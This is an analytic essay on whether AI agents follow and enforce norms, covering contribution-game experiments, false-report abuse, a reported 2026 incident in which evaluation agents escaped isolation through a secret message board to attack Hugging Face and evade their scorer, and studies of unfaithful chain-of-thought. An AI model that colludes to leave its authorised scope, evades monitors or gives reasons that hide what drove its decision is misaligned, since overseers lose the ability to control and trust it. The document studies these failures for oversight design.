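An agent can follow a norm without helping to enforce it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven identical models played a contribution game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a common fund, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. As in Pitt and colleagues' experiment, a selfish agent would give nothing. Agents could join an institution without sanctions or one where a member could spend a token to take 3 away from another member or to give another member 1.

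| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the institution with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but almost never punished. Punishment therefore explains little of its cooperation, and we can't tell from the game how it would act among persistent free-riders. The models trained to reason at length before answering mostly contributed less. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

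*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar difference between language-model agents and people. The option to punish raises human contributions in the final round by roughly twelve tokens, but it did not increase cooperation among language-model agents of any size tested. A designer who copies an institution that works for people should therefore test it with the agents that will use it.

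Agents can also use sanctions to attack one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated competing marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing fleets that share a lake. Half of the agents in each population were good and half bad. One set of bad agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. All agents were instructed to follow the norms and report violations, and any report removed its target from the game.

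In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this accuracy was strategic, since removing a rival who overfishes leaves more fish, whereas in the other two simulations an agent benefits from removing any rival.

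Their most robust remedy gives each agent a reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a checker has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. Each false report costs more than the last. The system checks an accused agent once the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 2/3, which is a newcomer's starting reputation. Suppose an agent has filed ten true and ten false reports. With k = 3, its reputation is 12/178, or about 0.07, so it would take ten such accusers to trigger a check. If every report counted equally, its reputation would be 12/23, or about 0.52, and two would be enough.

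Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms in twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent, scoring how well each removed violators while sparing compliant agents, where a score of 1 is no better than chance. The mechanism with escalating penalties came first or second in eleven combinations and never scored below 1.77. A harsher rule that removed anyone who filed a false report sometimes did better, but in one case it scored 0.72 because it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. The researchers created the bad agents deliberately, so a designer can't use the results to estimate how common such abuse would be among ordinary agents.

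### Outside the authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

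*Norms at a Price* interprets the message board as a convention that the agents formed where nobody was monitoring, partly to evade the scorer they expected to audit them. METR concluded, somewhat differently, that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

The incident shows that learning agents can leave their authorised scope together, and that isolation, like the metro gate, is a barrier rather than a hard constraint. It doesn't give a violation rate for ordinary use. The 700 agents influenced one another, so their actions count as one event rather than 700 independent decisions to break a norm. The count also doesn't show how many agents recognised that a norm applied and broke it anyway, or whether a penalty in training would have prevented the attack.

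### Has anyone tested procedural norms on learners?

Learning agents comply with norms in the decision sense, but apparently not in the institutional sense, since none of these experiments gave a learner an official role and measured whether it did its duty.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides the clearest test of compliance in the decision sense. It writes procedures as weighted constraints on an agent's steps, such as searching before answering. An agent's compliance score is 1 minus the violated constraints' share of the total weight. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples. Half of the reward depended on the compliance score, and the rest depended on the answer and on similarity to a reference solution. On unfamiliar patterns, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and correct answers by 38 points. The gains extended to tools with new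 names, so the model had probably learned more than a fixed list of tool calls.

Elkoussy and Perez also tested filters on seven larger models, running each model 360 times in each setting. One filter blocked a wrong step and warned the agent, but allowed the step if the agent repeated it. This filter improved compliance in five models. Agents rarely repeated a blocked step, so most of the violations look like mistakes rather than deliberate choices. A stricter filter, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst setting for four of the seven models because agents had no chance to recover.

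These tasks used simple arithmetic tools, and skipping a step brought the agent no benefit. They therefore measure whether a model can follow a procedure, but not whether it will when a shortcut would benefit it. The scoring also allows meeting some constraints to offset violating others. A medical assistant that skipped a vital safety check carrying a tenth of the weight, but met every other constraint, would still score 0.9.

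Other tests mix the two kinds of norm. The travel manual's requirement to check the distance first is a procedural norm in the decision sense, while its ban on short flights is substantive, so a single compliance rate covers both. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests from company manuals, includes approval steps that must come before a purchase. *SOPBench* (2025) tests agents on standard operating procedures but, like *MANTRA*, does not single out officials.

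Ye and Steinhardt's request to report violations comes closest to a procedural norm in the institutional sense, since it serves the other norms. But it applied to every agent, and reporting was voluntary. Ye and Steinhardt counted true and false reports but did not count violations that an agent saw and failed to report.

A designer could test this directly in the computing pool by making one learner the monitor, deducting reward for each inspection, and counting both the overdraws it misses and those it reports falsely. Raising the cap halfway through would show whether the monitor had learned to enforce the current cap or only to punish draws above the original one.

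## Can a norm on how an agent reasons be checked?

A researcher can test a learning monitor by counting its reports, because a report is an act that leaves a trace. But some norms govern what happens before the act. Suppose the computing pool appoints an allocator for spare units, and the allocator must decide by need and ignore who owns the requesting agent. This norm is procedural in the decision sense, and so is a duty to notify the other agents before allocating anything. Others can observe the steps of a public procedure, such as notifying, voting, logging and obtaining approval, but not private deliberation, such as weighing interests or ignoring an attribute.

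A monitor can miss public steps too. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that most proposals for monitoring norms assume every action is observable, and it offers algorithms for reconstructing actions the monitor did not observe. For example, if agent 4 has received a notice that only the allocator could have sent, the monitor can infer that the allocator sent it. This works because actions change things outside the agent. A step of deliberation may leave no trace except the decision, and other reasoning could have led to the same decision.

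### Agents with readable reasoning

An auditor can read the reasoning of some agents. Programmers of BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agents write the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as separate parts of the program. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists several languages for this, including Jason and GWENDOLEN. The allocator's plan could be "if I believe that agent A has requested units and that A's job is urgent, grant the request". The plan doesn't mention the owner, so it complies with the norm.

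In a longer program, a model checker can help. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one that exhaustively checks GWENDOLEN programs, using a temporal logic with an operator for what the agent believes. It checks the same code that the agent will run. An auditor could use it to test the property

always (grant(A) → believes urgent(A)).

This property is necessary but not sufficient. An allocator that believed a job was urgent, but granted the request because of who owned the job, would also satisfy it. The auditor must therefore also check which beliefs the plan uses and where they come from. If a trained classifier supplies the belief that a job is urgent, the classifier may have relied on the owner, and the auditor can't tell this from the program's text.

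### What would the norm refer to in a trained network?

A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so researchers have to work out what algorithm it follows. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one algorithm can be found for a given network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs.

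Researchers found 85 circuits in one neural network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. The researchers also looked in the network for two different algorithms for the task. Both passed the standard test, which checks whether changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. If a norm required one of these algorithms and prohibited the other, one auditor could find compliance and another a violation, with equally good evidence.

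Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that large language models may differ. They found more explanations in larger networks, but fewer when they trained a network on several tasks at once.

The result matters more for norms that tell an agent to weigh something than for norms that tell it to ignore something. "Weigh each agent's need against the cost" refers to internal steps that may not correspond to anything identifiable in the network. "Ignore the owner" implies that changing only the owner should never change the decision, and an auditor can test this from the agent's behaviour without looking inside the network.

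### Two allocators with the same record

Suppose one allocator decides by need and another by who owns the requesting agent. The pool has handled 100 requests for spare units, 60 from a hospital's agents and 40 from a retailer's. All the hospital's jobs were urgent and none of the retailer's were. Both allocators would have granted the hospital's 60 requests and refused the retailer's 40.

An auditor can't use these outcomes to tell the allocators apart. Both allocators have approval rates of 100% and 0%, whether the auditor compares jobs by owner or by need. The comparison by owner makes the innocent allocator look biased, and the comparison by need makes the guilty one look fair. Statistical analysis can't separate the two factors either, because the record contains no urgent job from the retailer and no routine job from the hospital. More requests of the same kind wouldn't help, so the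 auditor has to create requests with the missing combinations.

| Test request | Allocator that uses need | Allocator that uses owner |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent job, hospital | Grants | Grants |
| The same job, owner changed to the retailer | Grants | Refuses |
| Routine job, retailer | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same job, owner changed to the hospital | Refuses | Grants |

Changing only the owner exposes the allocator that uses ownership. The record could also have exposed it if a few of the retailer's past jobs had been urgent and the record had shown which jobs were urgent.

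A third allocator could pass this test and still violate the norm. Suppose the hospital's job names all begin with "ward", and the allocator has learned to favour that word. Changing the owner field would not affect its decisions, so the auditor would have to think of changing the job name as well. A test with a small sample can also miss a small effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, warns that finding no significant difference between names does not show that a model is neutral.

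### Telling a model to ignore something

Economists used this kind of test on employers long before anyone used it on software. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers identical résumés under different names to measure the effect of race.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used the method to test a norm on how a model reasons. Five language models scored 60 résumés in a Japanese format under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to "completely disregard" the candidate's name and gender, the gap was still 0.14 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

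Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap. This was inevitable, since the male and female versions were then identical, but it shows the advantage of regimenting the input over instructing the model. The placeholders also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés, so the researchers had to exclude it from this comparison.

Even without a name, a job application can contain proxies for race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models favoured anonymous candidates who listed a historically Black college over those who listed a mainly white one. Instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender, in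 favour of Black and female candidates.

Karvonen and Marks reduced these differences by editing the models' internal activity. Let v be a vector of this activity, u the direction (a vector of length 1) that separates the model's average activity for two groups, and b the midpoint between the groups along u. The edit is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. It moves every candidate to the midpoint, so the model can't use that direction to tell the groups apart. In the open-weight models they edited, the remaining bias was always below 2.5 percentage points, and the edit also reduced the bias from colleges. Here a term in the norm did match something identifiable inside the model, even though the full algorithm remained unknown. The method requires access to the model's internals, however, which an institution usually lacks for agents that belong to others.

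### Do written reasons reflect what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were faithful, meaning that it reported what influenced the answer, an auditor could read it to check whether the model followed norms on deliberation.

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges this. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

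*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested option. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, it was 79.4% for an illicitly obtained answer key and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

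The higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young attributes the difference between that score and 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

The check also depends on which text the auditor can see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. An institution that receives only the answer and a short justification would miss most of the disclosures in the reasoning.

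Hints are artificial, so tests that change one attribute of a realistic case are more relevant to the allocator. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such unmentioned attributes in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. A language model proposes attributes that might matter, and a program varies each one and compares the decisions. The program flags an attribute if its effect is significant and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

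In one example, across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one, a net difference of about 92 approvals. Its reasoning mentioned religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the rest, it described the same debts as either manageable or too high. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method detected 85% of the biases. However, the method can detect bias only on attributes that someone or something has proposed, and changing one attribute may accidentally alter another.

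| Study | What the researchers changed | Model | Reasoning cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hint in a question | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hint in a question | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Hint in a question | Twelve open-weight models | 69.7% |
| Karvonen and Marks | Race or gender in a résumé | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 63 résumés |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Religion in a loan application | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% |

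*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It measures whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The results are compatible, because a model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem but can easily write a plausible justification for rejecting a résumé. "The job is urgent, so I grant the request" is also clear and complete, even when it comes from the allocator that bases its decision on the owner.

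Newer models may be harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's internal activity may be better evidence than its text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, predicted the use of hints at least as well as a language model that read the full reasoning.

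### Norms on acts, records and reasons given

An institution could stop regulating thought and regulate only acts, records and the reasons agents give. In the pool, the designer could replace "ignore the owner" with four requirements:

- The software removes the owner's name from each request before the allocator receives it.
- The software logs exactly what the allocator received.
- The allocator gives a reason for every refusal.
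- An auditor resubmits a sample of requests with other clues to the owner changed, such as job names, and the decisions stay the same.

Somebody can check each of these. The stated reasons are useful even if they don't reveal how the allocator decided. If the allocator says it refused a request because the job isn't urgent, the agent can contest this by showing the job's deadline, just as an institution can check a taxi's claim of a medical emergency. Other agents can also hold the allocator to that reason when a similar request arrives.

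But the allocator can now comply by giving an acceptable reason that played no part in its decision. Fining it when its stated reason mentions the owner could make this worse, because a learning agent can avoid the fine by changing what it writes without changing how it decides.

Norms on weighing lose more when they are replaced by requirements that can be checked. The designer can require the allocator to hear every applicant and answer their arguments, but an allocator that has already decided can do this too. An auditor can also increase one applicant's need step by step to see whether the decision changes. If it never does, the allocator gave that need too little weight to matter. If it does, the auditor still can't tell whether the allocator considered the applicant's situation or applied a fixed threshold.

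The replacement also protects agents less well in untested cases. A norm to decide by need would cover an urgent job from the retailer even if no such job had ever occurred, while tests would cover it only if the auditor had thought of it beforehand.

These losses seem acceptable for most decisions by learning agents, because the original norm offers little protection if nobody can detect a violation. When the reasoning itself matters, as in a decision to expel an agent, the designer could have a BDI agent make the final decision and use a language model only to establish the facts. An auditor could then read the decision rules and would need to test only the facts for hidden influences.
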